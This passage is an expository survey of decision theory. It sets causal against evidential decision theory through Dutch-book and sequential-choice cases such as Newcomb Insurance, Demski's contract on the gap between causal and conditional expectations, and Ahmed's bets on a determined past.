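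The loss depends on q staying where it started, and Schwarz argues that it shouldn't. An agent that comes to expect not to press should also conclude that the predictor forecast this. He finds three stable states for an agent that knows it will bet:

- It is sure of pressing and expects −$0.50. Not pressing would seem to give −$1.50.
- It is sure of not pressing and expects $0.50. Pressing would give −$0.50.
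- It is evenly undecided and expects $0. Settling on either action would give −$0.50.

Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that picks the best stable option. Under this version, the agent should not press, whatever the initial value of q, and so avoids the certain loss. A version that allows any stable option would seem to let the agent press and lose 50 cents.

Even the permissive version may avoid the loss, because the first state might not be stable. Suppose the agent is sure that it will press and that the predictor knows this. If it didn't press, it might conclude that the predictor had made a mistake, and then it wouldn't bet on the forecast. It would end up with $0, which is better than −$0.50, so pressing wouldn't look best. Schwarz thinks this reasoning is defensible but not obvious. The difficulty is common in sophisticated choice, which requires working out what an agent would believe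 after doing something it is sure it won't do.

Psycho Insurance is therefore a weaker case against CDT than the Opt-Out. It is a problem for only some versions of the theory, and its agent has a stable choice that usually makes money, whereas the buyer in the Adversarial Offer has no stable choice.

### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's other two-stage problem is about missed opportunities. Causalists often tell one-boxers that, whatever was in the opaque box, they could have had another $1,000 by taking both. Ahmed wanted to show that the same complaint applies to CDT agents.

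In Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast "one box" and nothing otherwise. After choosing which boxes to take, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
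|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Both plans that end with betting "right" are again dominated. "One box, bet right" always pays $50 less than "both boxes, bet wrong", and "both boxes, bet right" always pays $50 less than "one box, bet wrong". If the predictor's accuracy is R, betting "right" has an expected value of 100R − 75 dollars, so any agent who thinks R is above 0.75 will make that bet.

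A sophisticated CDT agent takes one box if it thinks "one box" is the more likely forecast, and both boxes if it thinks the opposite. A myopic agent does the reverse, because it expects to bet "wrong" later. Either way, the agent bets "right", and a different pair of choices would have paid $50 more.

The same is true of an EDT agent, which takes one box and bets "right". Ahmed accepts this. If the complaint applies to both theories, causalists can't use it to show that one-boxing is irrational.

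Spencer describes a variant in which one plan loses money for certain, unlike any plan in the table. The transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds either $50 or a $50 debt that the agent must repay. The bets are the same.

| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
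| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

If a CDT agent thinks the two forecasts are equally likely and knows that it will bet "right", taking one box is worth −$25 and taking both is worth −$15. It takes both and is certain to lose $15, although another plan would have guaranteed a gain of $25.

### Whether an agent could face Newcomb Insurance

Neal thinks ordinary statistics would be enough to set up Newcomb's problem, but he argues that nobody could set up Newcomb Insurance without simulating the participants' thoughts. Participants who use CDT to choose a whole plan will hesitate between the two undominated plans. As they lean towards "both boxes, bet wrong", they become more confident that the predictor forecast "both boxes", which makes "one box, bet wrong" look better. Leaning towards one box has the opposite effect.

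Neal imagines a screen that shows the participant's current choice and a button that changes it. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, but the participant can't tell exactly when time will run out. Whatever the screen shows at that moment is final. The participant keeps pressing the button, so the final choice depends on their precise timing and is effectively random to a predictor who relies on statistics.

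If the final choice is unpredictable, the participant has no reason to trust the prediction. Let p be their credence that the predictor forecast "one box" and q the chance that they end up taking one. The forecast is then right with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The two plans look equally good when p is 0.5, and in that case the forecast has a 0.5 chance of being right for any q. Betting "right" then loses $25 on average, so nobody would want to make the bet that causes the conflict.

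A detailed simulation might predict even the button presses, but participants would then have to accept that they might be the simulation. Neal calculates that under CDT they should then take one box and bet "right", with an expected payoff close to $125. The same choices are correct under EDT.

The argument works best against participants who choose a whole plan or are myopic. Neal grants that sophisticated choice seems stable, because leaning towards one box makes one box look better. He doubts that a first impression should settle the matter, but a predictor could still collect data on people who let it do so.

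Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer, where a CDT buyer also wavers. If wavering made every buyer's choice effectively random, the seller couldn't make a profit. But the rock-paper-scissors bot's record suggests that some buyers would still be predictable, and a seller who ran a computerised buyer's code would reproduce its wavering.

### Whether an agent answers for its later choices

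Many causalists accept these cases but deny that they reveal a mistake. Ahmed's argument assumes that if a single choice is irrational when an identifiable alternative would have been better, then so is a sequence of choices. Weirich (2015), reviewing *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that agents directly control only their current choice. They control a sequence indirectly, by making each choice in it, so a sequence is rational if each of its choices is.

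Schwarz defends the same view in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, using the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. A player can be right to defect while admitting that mutual cooperation would have been better, because one player can't bring it about alone. Schwarz thinks an agent should regard its own future choices as it would the other player's. When it takes one box in Newcomb Insurance, it may see that taking both and betting "wrong" would pay more, but it knows that it won't bet "wrong" later.

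Schwarz admits the result is strange. An agent that follows his preferred version of CDT avoids the sure loss in Psycho Insurance, but in Newcomb Insurance it still chooses "one box, bet right", a plan it would reject if it could make both choices at once. The agent's desires don't change between the stages, and it learns nothing except what it has just done.

Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, finds that the ability to choose a whole plan can even be a disadvantage, because it is bad news about what the predictor put in the box. Suppose the agent may also toss a coin that the predictor can't foresee. The only plan this version of CDT would settle on is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which gives an average of $75. An agent that chooses one step at a time takes one box, bets "right" and gets $125 from a perfect predictor.

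Spencer also uses the prisoner's dilemma to excuse the certain loss of $15 in his variant of Newcomb Insurance. He assumes the predictor is 90% accurate and treats the agent at each stage as a separate player. The earlier self does better by taking both boxes whichever bet follows, and the later self does better by betting "right" whichever boxes the earlier one took. Spencer thinks both choices are rational, so he doesn't think losing money over time is enough to refute CDT.

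The comparison is imperfect because prisoners want different things, while both selves want the agent to have as much money as possible. Schwarz raises this point about a case of Gallow's, in which an agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in a cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and an invoice for $100 in the one before. If the predictor foresaw which box the agent would take first, swapping is $40 better than keeping that box, whether or not the predictor also foresaw the swap. A CDT agent that trusts the predictor therefore always swaps. If the predictor is never wrong, the agent always pays $60 for an empty box.

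Gallow calls this a tragedy of the commons among the agent's successive selves. Schwarz replies that people who all care only about the same total can't face such a tragedy, and compares the case to Newcomb's problem instead. The predictor leaves CDT agents with a bill and EDT agents with an empty box, so the two kinds of agent don't have the same opportunities at the second stage. That defense doesn't work in the Opt-Out, because refusing both offers costs nothing whatever the seller predicted.

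### Two Doors

Spencer's own argument against CDT relies on his Guaranteed Principle, which says that a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount. A decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it, and forces an amount if every option would yield it. The reasoning behind the principle is that extra options can't harm someone who is sure to choose well among them.

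Spencer tests CDT against this principle with a case called Two Rooms (also known as Two Doors), in which an agent can enter one of two rooms. The first contains $35, and the second contains the Frustrater, with its two boxes and its envelope of $40.

The second room offers a guaranteed $40, but a CDT agent knows that once inside it will take a box instead, and that the box will probably be empty. Entering the room is therefore worth almost nothing if the predictor is almost perfect, and $26 with the weaker predictor in one of Spencer's examples. Both are less than $35, so the agent takes the $35.

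Spencer doesn't blame the agent for its choice of room. Someone with a brain lesion that made them choose badly would also be right to avoid the second room. But if CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, its followers shouldn't need to protect themselves from their own decisions.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't help here. If the agent thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, its earlier and later selves both value entering the second room and taking a box at $50, and taking the envelope at $40. They agree that every plan for the second room is better than $35, but the agent still chooses the first room.

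The Opt-Out has the same structure. If the buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box, then on both days he values the plans "buy B1" and "buy B2" at $0.50 each and "buy nothing" at $0. All three are better than losing 20 cents, yet on Monday he chooses to lose 20 cents. So Spencer's excuse for the insurance case does not apply to the Opt-Out.

Solomon replies that a risk-averse causalist may take the envelope and can therefore enter the second room expecting $40. He concedes that this doesn't help causalists who think such risk aversion irrational. Risk aversion also offers limited protection in the Opt-Out. A buyer who squares probabilities won't buy a box for a prize of $3, so he won't pay on Monday to avoid buying one. But if the seller is 90% accurate and the prize is $5, this buyer will buy on Tuesday, because an even chance of $5 is worth $1.25 to him. On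 Monday he values a 10% chance of $5 at only 5 cents, so he would pay up to 95 cents to avoid the purchase. A risk-neutral buyer would pay at most 50 cents.

### What changes between Monday and Tuesday

CDT agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines them, they would pay to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in that box. After the examination, they take both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't consider this a flaw in CDT, because the examination ends the agent's control over what goes into the box.

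No such event separates the two choices in the Opt-Out. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over the boxes on Monday than on Tuesday, and he learns nothing about them in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that his valuation changes only because CDT treats the present choice differently from past and future ones. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces the problem to the same source and rejects the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own actions that lets them disregard correlations any observer can see.

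A causalist can answer that the two figures measure different things. On Monday, the buyer is valuing "whichever box I end up buying", and the seller is good at leaving that box empty. On Tuesday, he is valuing B1 and B2 individually, and by his current beliefs at least one of them is a good buy. The two figures are therefore consistent. Even so, on Monday he expects the purchase to lose him money, on Tuesday he approves of it, and as soon as he has paid he expects a loss again. The point about control justifies Monday's payment, which would make sense under any theory, but it gives the buyer no reason to trust the one valuation that differs from the other two.

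Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments. Someone who accepts those arguments and also follows CDT needs a reason to disregard this one.

Arguments from sequences of choices call for caution in general. EDT also has inconsistencies, and *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson, 2024) describes a sequence in which it predictably earns less than CDT. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions behind these charges would make any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates inconsistent over time. If so, inconsistency alone can't count against CDT in particular, and the argument has to rest on the certain loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that philosophers need to better understand what such sequences prove. But a causalist who refuses to consider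 such sequences at all must still explain why anyone should buy a box in the one-step offer.

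## Betting on the gap between causal and conditional expectations

The certain loss in the Opt-Out depends on a seller who fills the boxes according to a prediction. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a more general method. A bookmaker can take any decision in which an option's causal expectation differs from its conditional expectation, leave the payoffs unchanged, and add two side bets. Demski sketched the idea in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and published a more rigorous version in 2020.

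Demski uses "CDT" for any rule that ranks options by what would happen if the agent took them, including rules based on logical counterfactuals as well as those based on physical causes.

### The contract

Let cdt(a) be the causal expectation of an option a, and edt(a) its conditional expectation. P(a) is the agent's credence that it will take a, and U is whatever it ends up getting from the original decision. Suppose that cdt(a) is larger than edt(a) and that P(a) is above zero. The bookmaker makes two offers:

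1. Just before the choice, she sells the agent a contract for 2d. If the agent takes a, the contract pays cdt(a) − U, and the agent owes her the difference if U turns out to be larger than cdt(a). If the agent takes any other option, the contract is void.
2. As part of the choice itself, she offers to buy the contract back for d. Every option now comes in two versions, one with the resale and one without.

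Before the choice, a CDT agent treats its own future action like any other event, as the buyer did on Monday. It expects U to average edt(a) if it takes a, so the contract is worth P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)) to it. This value is positive, and the agent buys as long as 2d is less than this value.

When choosing, the agent values the contract by its causal expectation. For option a, the agent expects U to average cdt(a), so the contract is worth cdt(a) − cdt(a) = 0. For any other option, the contract is void and also worth 0. Selling adds d in both cases, so a CDT agent prefers each option with the resale to the same option without it.

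The agent has paid 2d, got d back and no longer holds a contract, so it is d poorer than if it had made the same choice without trading, whatever U turns out to be. If edt(a) is larger, the bookmaker sells a contract that pays U − cdt(a) instead, and the rest works the same way.

Suppose action a is opening a box that holds either $10 or nothing. The agent is 50% confident that the money is there, but would be only 20% confident if it learned that it was going to open the box. So cdt(a) is $5 and edt(a) is $2. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will open the box, and the bookmaker sets d at $0.10.

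The contract pays $5 if the agent opens an empty box and costs it $5 if it opens a full one. Given that the agent opens the box, the contract is worth 0.8 × $5 − 0.2 × $5 = $3 on average. The agent has a 10% chance of opening the box, so the contract is worth $0.30 beforehand, and the agent buys it for $0.20. At the moment of choice, the agent values the contract at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $5 = $0 if it opens the box and $0 if it doesn't. It therefore sells the contract for $0.10, losing $0.10 overall.

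### An agent that sees the resale coming

As described so far, the scheme has the same flaw as the refund offer, because an agent that foresees the resale won't buy.

In Demski's first sketch, the agent gets the later offer whether or not it accepts the earlier one, which avoids this problem. The sketch uses *Death in Damascus* and puts the bets in the opposite order. A CDT agent that is evenly undecided between the cities gives itself a 50% chance of surviving in either. When it chooses a city, it can also stake 1 unit of utility on a bet that returns 3 if it survives. The bet has a causal expectation of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent takes it. Once it has chosen, it expects to die, so it will accept 0.5 units in exchange for promising to give up 3 if it survives. If it does survive, the two transfers of 3 cancel, so it loses 0.5 units whether it lives or dies.

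The agent knows all this when it makes the first bet. But it also knows that it will make the promise whether or not it makes that bet, and it expects an even worse result from promising without the bet (0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1).

The same fix works for the later version. Suppose the bookmaker offers 10 cents for the contract to any agent, including one that never bought it and would have to issue it. When the time comes, a CDT agent thinks issuing the contract costs it nothing, so it will take the 10 cents. When deciding whether to buy, the agent foresees this. It can either buy the contract and sell it back, losing 10 cents, or not buy and later issue one, which it now values at $0.10 − $0.30 = −$0.20. So it buys, although it could have kept all its money by ignoring both offers.

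Demski changed the order of the bets because of an objection from another researcher, Alex Appel. Appel imagined an agent choosing between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. If a cosmic ray disrupted its decision, the agent would lose 1,000. The agent expects to go left, so going right would be strong evidence that a ray had hit it. The causal expectation of going right is −10, but the conditional expectation is about −1,010.

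With the bets in their original order, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right to exploit this gap. She could sell the agent a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right unharmed. But going right would then be the best option, so it would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray, and the gap would disappear. Appel concluded that the sketch worked for *Death in Damascus* but not in general. If the conditional bet comes first, as in the contract, the bookmaker doesn't need to tempt the agent to go right.

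### How the loss depends on the probability of the option

The agent will pay at most P(a) times the gap for the contract, so the possible loss shrinks as the option becomes less likely. If the gap stays at $3, the figures are:

| P(a) | Contract is worth | d must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.50 | $0.75 |
| 10% | $0.30 | $0.15 |
| 1% | $0.03 | $0.015 |
| 0% | $0 | no sale |

In the cosmic ray case, the gap is 1,000 units. If the agent has one chance in a million of going right, the contract is worth only a thousandth of a unit.

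Demski is more lenient than the classical theory of Dutch books, which treats any certain loss, however small, as a failure of rationality. A reasoner with limited time will always have some inconsistencies, and it makes sense to correct the ones that cause the largest losses first. Large gaps are therefore more tolerable for options that the agent will almost certainly not take.

In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, suppose an agent has credence b that it will take both boxes. Its causal expectation of taking one box is then $800,000b lower than its conditional expectation. The probability of taking one box is 1 − b, so the contract is worth $800,000 × b × (1 − b). That is $200,000 for an agent that is 50% sure of taking both boxes and $7,920 for one that is 99% sure. An agent that is completely sure of taking both boxes can't lose anything this way.

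Many causalists could therefore take both boxes without worrying about Demski's bookmaker. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer is in a worse position because all of his options are unstable. If he thinks he has a 50% chance of choosing B1 and a 50% chance of choosing B2, the gap for each is 75 cents, so a contract on B1 is worth 37.5 cents to him.

### Whether agents know what they will do

A causalist could object that an agent that knows its own decision rule can calculate what it will choose, so the chosen option has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. The two expectations are then equal for the chosen option, because supposing something the agent already knows to be true changes nothing. The bookmaker can't sell a contract for the other options.

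Demski accepts this reasoning but thinks real agents are rarely so certain of what they will choose. Even a deterministic program may be unable to calculate its choice before making it. A causalist who insists on certainty also gives up CDT's usual account of *Death in Damascus*, in which the man wavers between the cities.

Demski also replies that decision theories are supposed to advise all kinds of agents, including those that don't always follow the theory. Causalists also assume this when they use the smoker's gene against EDT, since it is hard to see how a committed follower of either theory would end up in the smoker's position. If CDT gives bad advice to an agent that is unsure what it will do, causalists can't excuse it by saying a perfect CDT agent would have been sure.

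One could also build uncertainty into the agent. It might choose at random on rare occasions to learn about its options, or it might follow a "chicken rule" and refuse to do anything it can prove it will do. Demski came to rely less on random exploration as a justification, and says the argument applies only to options with a positive probability.

A weaker result holds even when the probability of a is zero, provided edt(a) can be defined without ordinary conditional probability, which leaves it undefined. The bookmaker pays the agent to accept a contract that the agent expects never to take effect. If the agent then considers a, CDT ranks "take a and pay to cancel the contract" above simply taking a. But the bookmaker never collects the cancellation fee, because the agent never takes a.

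### What the bookmaker knows and what the bets change

The bookmaker needs to know only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), all of which the agent also knows. She doesn't predict the agent's choice, and her profit is the same whatever the agent chooses.

It is harder to justify the assumption that the bets don't affect how likely the agent is to take action a. A bet on one's own action can be a reason to perform it. Someone who stands to win $1,000 by ordering red wine will probably order red wine. One commenter suggested that buying the contract would change the agent's expectations, and therefore its choice, so the argument could at most limit how far the two expectations can differ.

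Demski replies that the bookmaker can make the bets as small as she likes, for example by multiplying every payment by 0.001. Such bets would change the choice only if two options were exactly tied. This happens in *Death in Damascus* when the man is evenly undecided, but even there the contract shouldn't change his choice, because CDT values it at zero under every option and the resale adds the same d to each.

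The contract has that value only if cdt(a) stays the same between the sale and the choice, so the bookmaker needs an agent whose beliefs have settled, even if it hasn't chosen yet. Suppose the contract specifies $5, but by the time of the choice the agent thinks opening the box is worth $4. The contract would then be worth $1 to an agent that opens the box, so the agent wouldn't sell it for 10 cents.

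Dutch book arguments usually assume that bets don't interfere with each other or with the events they are about. In Schwarz's example of interference, someone has already staked a large sum on buying no more bets that day, so she may refuse any further bet, however good it looks in isolation. Demski's argument needs no stronger assumptions than other Dutch book arguments, but anyone who distrusts those has the same reason to distrust this one. Demski concedes that different laws of probability might apply to actions we can influence, but doesn't know what those laws would be. People do bet on outcomes they can influence, such as elections in which they can vote.

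### Mennen's objection about exploration

MIRI (2021) drew attention to a critique by Alex Mennen, who asks where the positive probabilities come from. Suppose an agent has a clearly better option than opening the box, but a randomising device makes it open the box 10% of the time. It buys the contract for $0.20. When the time comes, it intends to take the better option and sell the contract for $0.10. If it does so, it loses $0.10. If the device intervenes, the agent opens the box still holding the contract and gains an average of $3.00 − $0.20 = $2.80. Its average gain overall is 0.1 × $2.80 − 0.9 × $0.10 = $0.19.

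This isn't a Dutch book, because the contract's value comes from the very cases in which the agent doesn't get to sell it. Mennen adds that the agent would keep the contract even if it could still choose whether to resell it after the device had intervened. The $5 figure describes what would happen if the agent opened the box on purpose, so it isn't a reason to expect $5 when the device has made the choice.

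Demski agrees that this agent isn't certain to lose money, but maintains that CDT still recommends the losing trades. The device is part of the agent's algorithm, while CDT itself ranks only the options, and it ranks every option with the resale above the same option without the resale. This reply seems to concede the main point, that nobody can reliably use the contract to take money from the agent if the randomising device is its only source of uncertainty. Another commenter suggested describing such cases within CDT by treating the algorithm's output as the action and any malfunction as a chance event in the environment.

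Mennen also considers an agent that is uncertain only because it may receive more information before it chooses. If the contract specifies the causal expectation at the time of sale, the agent may no longer hold that expectation when it chooses, and may want to keep the contract. If the contract refers to the agent's causal expectation at the time of choice, the agent won't buy it, because it knows the contract could pay only if it took an option that looked inferior at the time, which it won't do.

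Mennen's examples don't cover agents that are unsure because they haven't finished working out what to do. Demski is concerned with these agents and draws on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical facts before proving them. Such a reasoner may be unable to tell which of its options has the highest expectation until it chooses. The theory allows it to lose only a limited amount to bookmakers. Demski therefore expects the causal and conditional expectations to converge for any kind of action that the agent continues to have a real chance of taking.

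### Whether the agent learns something by choosing

Some critics told Demski that the agent has a good reason to change its mind about the contract. When it chooses, it learns what it will do, and it is reasonable to revise a bet in light of new information.

Demski answers that the agent observes nothing between the two offers. It evaluates each option by supposing that it takes that option, which isn't the same as knowing that it will. Even new information wouldn't excuse the loss. It can be sensible to buy a ticket for an outdoor concert and sell it at a loss if the forecast turns bad, but not if one already knows that one will sell it at a loss whatever the forecast says. The CDT agent sells the contract whichever option it chooses, so learning its choice can't explain why it bought the contract.

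The argument is now about consistency over time, and EDT has its own problems with consistency. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), Demski asks why anyone should single out the one kind of inconsistency that affects CDT but not EDT. A partial answer, from the later version of the argument, is that EDT is consistent over time as long as payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. In that case, a later choice's contribution to the agent's earlier expectation equals its later conditional expectation times the probability of reaching that point, so the agent ranks its options the same way at both times. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, yet CDT agents still want to commit in advance to taking one box.

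### Whether agents can have credences about their own choices

The contract is worth $0.30 only because the agent gives itself a 10% chance of opening the box. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn have argued that people can't rationally have credences about their own choices while they are deciding what to do. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it "absurd" to assign subjective probabilities to things one can bring about as one pleases.

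Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gives several reasons to reject this view. Someone deliberating is uncertain about what they will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. They can also compare how likely their options are. A diner who can't decide between red and white wine still knows that they are more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. On the view he rejects, a credence someone has this morning about tonight's choice would also have to vanish when they start deliberating and reappear when they finish, without any new evidence.

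In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a modest version of Levi's view. They compare a deliberating agent to the detective Miss Marple, who was 75% confident at lunch that the butler did it and is now thinking over new evidence. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, but she hasn't formed a new one yet. Credences about one's own choices may be suspended in the same way. Liu and Price accept that Marple still has a credence if "credence" can mean a record of her earlier opinion, so they think the dispute is partly about terminology.

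Other philosophers side with Hájek. Liu and Price list Ahmed, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz among those who find the case for Levi's view weak or the view itself false. Joyce himself defends CDT. He argues that it doesn't require people to predict their own actions, but that being able to form beliefs about those actions while deliberating is essential to human freedom.

Levi's view wouldn't give a causalist much protection anyway. It allows credences before deliberation begins, and the bookmaker can sell the contract then. It also rules out credences about more than the agent's own options. Hájek points out that someone who expects a twin to make the same choice couldn't have a credence about the twin's choice either, because that would fix the credence about their own. The same is true of a reliable predictor's forecast. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is 50% confident that the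 million is there must also be 50% confident that it will take both boxes. Without a credence about the forecast, CDT can still recommend taking both boxes, which is better whether or not the million is there, but it can't determine whether B1 or B2 is the better buy in the Adversarial Offer.

Some philosophers make the related proposal that a deliberating agent should treat its choice as independent of everything in the past, including the forecast. The causal and conditional expectations would then be equal, and EDT would also recommend taking both boxes. According to Schwarz, the best argument Ahmed finds for this proposal is that "what will I do?" amounts to "what should I do?" for someone deliberating. A gambling addict's past lapses are evidence that she will gamble again, but they don't give her a reason to gamble, so she should ignore them.

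Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that such evidence should affect only the prediction. Schwarz agrees that the proposal is implausible. The addict can use her history to predict what she will do without treating that history as a reason to do it.

### Agreement without adopting EDT

Demski presents the contract as a precise version of an argument for EDT by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano points out that someone choosing between L and R will either pick L and face the outcomes they expect given L, or pick R and face the outcomes they expect given R. They never expect to face the outcomes in a causal calculation that ignores what their choice reveals, so he sees no reason to use that calculation.

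Demski draws the weaker conclusion that the causal and conditional expectations should be equal for any option the agent might take. A forecaster can use the rule that P(rain) and P(no rain) must add up to 1 to check whether their credences conflict, but not to work out how likely rain is. Similarly, Demski's requirement implies that $5 and $2 can't both be right for the same box, but it doesn't require the agent to calculate one figure from the other.

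Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, gives a reason for accepting the requirement that doesn't depend on bookmakers. In a game of matching pennies, the opponent sees the agent's move before replying, so the agent always gets 0, though the other move would have won 1. A CDT agent that plays many rounds comes to value each move at 1/2. If it can sit out for a payoff of 1/4, it keeps playing and keeps getting 0. Its estimates are wrong in the same direction every time, and it could correct them from its own records. Demski thinks a learning agent shouldn't have causal expectations that it could correct in this way. The principle doesn't apply to actions that the agent stops taking, since it gets no further evidence about them.

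In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski rejects the permissive view that almost any beliefs about what would happen are acceptable as long as they are right about the action taken. Sam Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive view, came to agree with the Dutch book argument. But Demski also rejects calculating causal expectations directly from conditional ones, because agents that do so refuse an apparently safe crossing in the Troll Bridge problem. Demski prefers to keep the two calculations separate and add constraints that make their results match in real situations, but hasn't yet worked out what those constraints are.

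Even the weaker conclusion can require causalists to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it will take both boxes. Under CDT, taking one box is worth $180,000, but the conditional expectation is $900,000. If the agent changes its causal expectations to match the conditional ones, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, it should take one box. An agent certain of taking both boxes already meets the requirement and can go on taking both.

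## Bets that need no predictor

Demski's bookmaker needs an agent that already sees a correlation between its choice and something it can't affect, but she doesn't have to predict anything. In most of the cases so far, the correlation comes from a predictor, and a causalist may doubt that anyone will ever meet one good enough. Ahmed noticed that it could come from the laws of physics instead. If determinism is true, the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together fix all later events, including every choice, so each choice is perfectly correlated with facts about the distant past.

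### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Suzie must choose between two bets on P. P is the proposition that the state of the world long ago and the actual laws of nature together determine that she will take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true, but she thinks she is free to take either bet. By "free", Ahmed means only that a decision theory should be able to guide her choice. To keep P from referring to itself, he has her take Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is then only the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, determines that she lowers her hand.

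Suzie can't affect what happened 10 million years ago, so CDT holds her credence in P fixed. If that credence is p, her causal expectations are:

- Bet 1: $10p − $1(1 − p) = $11p − $1
- Bet 2: $1p − $10(1 − p) = $11p − $10

Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of p, so CDT recommends it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, P must be false, and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P must be true, and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2. A bookmaker could take $1 from a CDT agent in every round without forecasting anything.

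Once Suzie is sure that she will take Bet 1, she concludes that P is false and expects to lose $1. But she also thinks that Bet 2 would cost her $10, so CDT still recommends Bet 1. In the Adversarial Offer, by contrast, CDT's advice is not stable.

The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and many causalists take both boxes even then. Ahmed thinks they can't dismiss his case as easily, because perfect predictors exist only in science fiction, while many sensible people believe in determinism. He also reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, and that the causalists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1.

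One objection is that two of the four results in the table can't occur, since nobody can take Bet 1 while P is true, or Bet 2 while P is false. Without those results, Bet 1 always loses $1 and Bet 2 always wins $1. Ahmed answers that CDT requires including them. Before Suzie decides, she gives P some credence, and since her choice can't affect P, she must give the same credence to "if I took Bet 1, P would be true". Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that CDT can't calculate an expected utility at all, because the reasoning that supports two-boxing gives these impossible combinations a positive probability, but they have no sensible value.

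Ahmed also has a version without determinism. Suppose Q is a claim about the distant past, and the laws make it 80% likely that Suzie's choice matches whether Q is true, where lowering her hand matches Q and raising it matches not-Q. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Bet 1 is still better by $2 whether or not Q is true, but it loses 20 cents on average, while Bet 2 gains 20 cents. This version is less embarrassing for a causalist because it is hard to distinguish from Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor.

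### Versions the agent can refuse

Suzie has to take one of the bets, so her loss doesn't meet the condition that an exploited agent must be able to walk away. She would avoid the loss if she could also refuse both bets for free. If she were sure she would refuse, she would conclude that P is false and expect either bet to lose.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe a bet that Simone can refuse at no cost. She is 99% confident in H, a proposition about the past. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. She also knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet, so if she does bet, H is false and she loses $10. Yet CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Simone might still avoid the loss, because her confidence in H falls as she comes to expect to bet, and once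 it drops below about 0.1%, CDT favors refusing.

Combining Ahmed's idea with the Adversarial Offer rules out this escape. Suppose an agent that is certain of determinism can buy one of two tickets for $1, or buy nothing. Each ticket pays $3 unless the past determined that the agent would buy that ticket. The past can't have determined both that the agent would buy ticket 1 and that it would buy ticket 2, so the agent's credences in these two possibilities add up to at most 1. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or less, and CDT values the corresponding ticket at $0.50 or more after subtracting the price. The agent buys a ticket and is certain to lose $1.

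### Quantum bets

Some experiments with pairs of particles produce correlations that could trouble CDT without any assumption that the agent is sure of determinism. A source sends one particle of each pair to each of two distant detectors. Someone sets each detector to 1, 2 or 3, which stand for three directions 120 degrees apart, and each detector then shows a plus or a minus. Quantum mechanics allows the particles to be entangled, which means that they share a single state that nobody can reduce to a separate state for each. With a suitable labelling of the results, entangled pairs behave like this:

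- When the two settings are the same, the results always agree.
- When the two settings are different, the results agree a quarter of the time.

The perfect agreement suggests that both particles leave the source with the same instructions, which specify a result for each setting. There are three settings and only two possible results, so at least two settings must share a result. The detectors would therefore agree for at least one of the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. If the instructions had nothing to do with how people choose the settings, they would agree at least a third of the time on average across these three pairs. They actually agree a quarter of the time. This is a simple version of a theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964.

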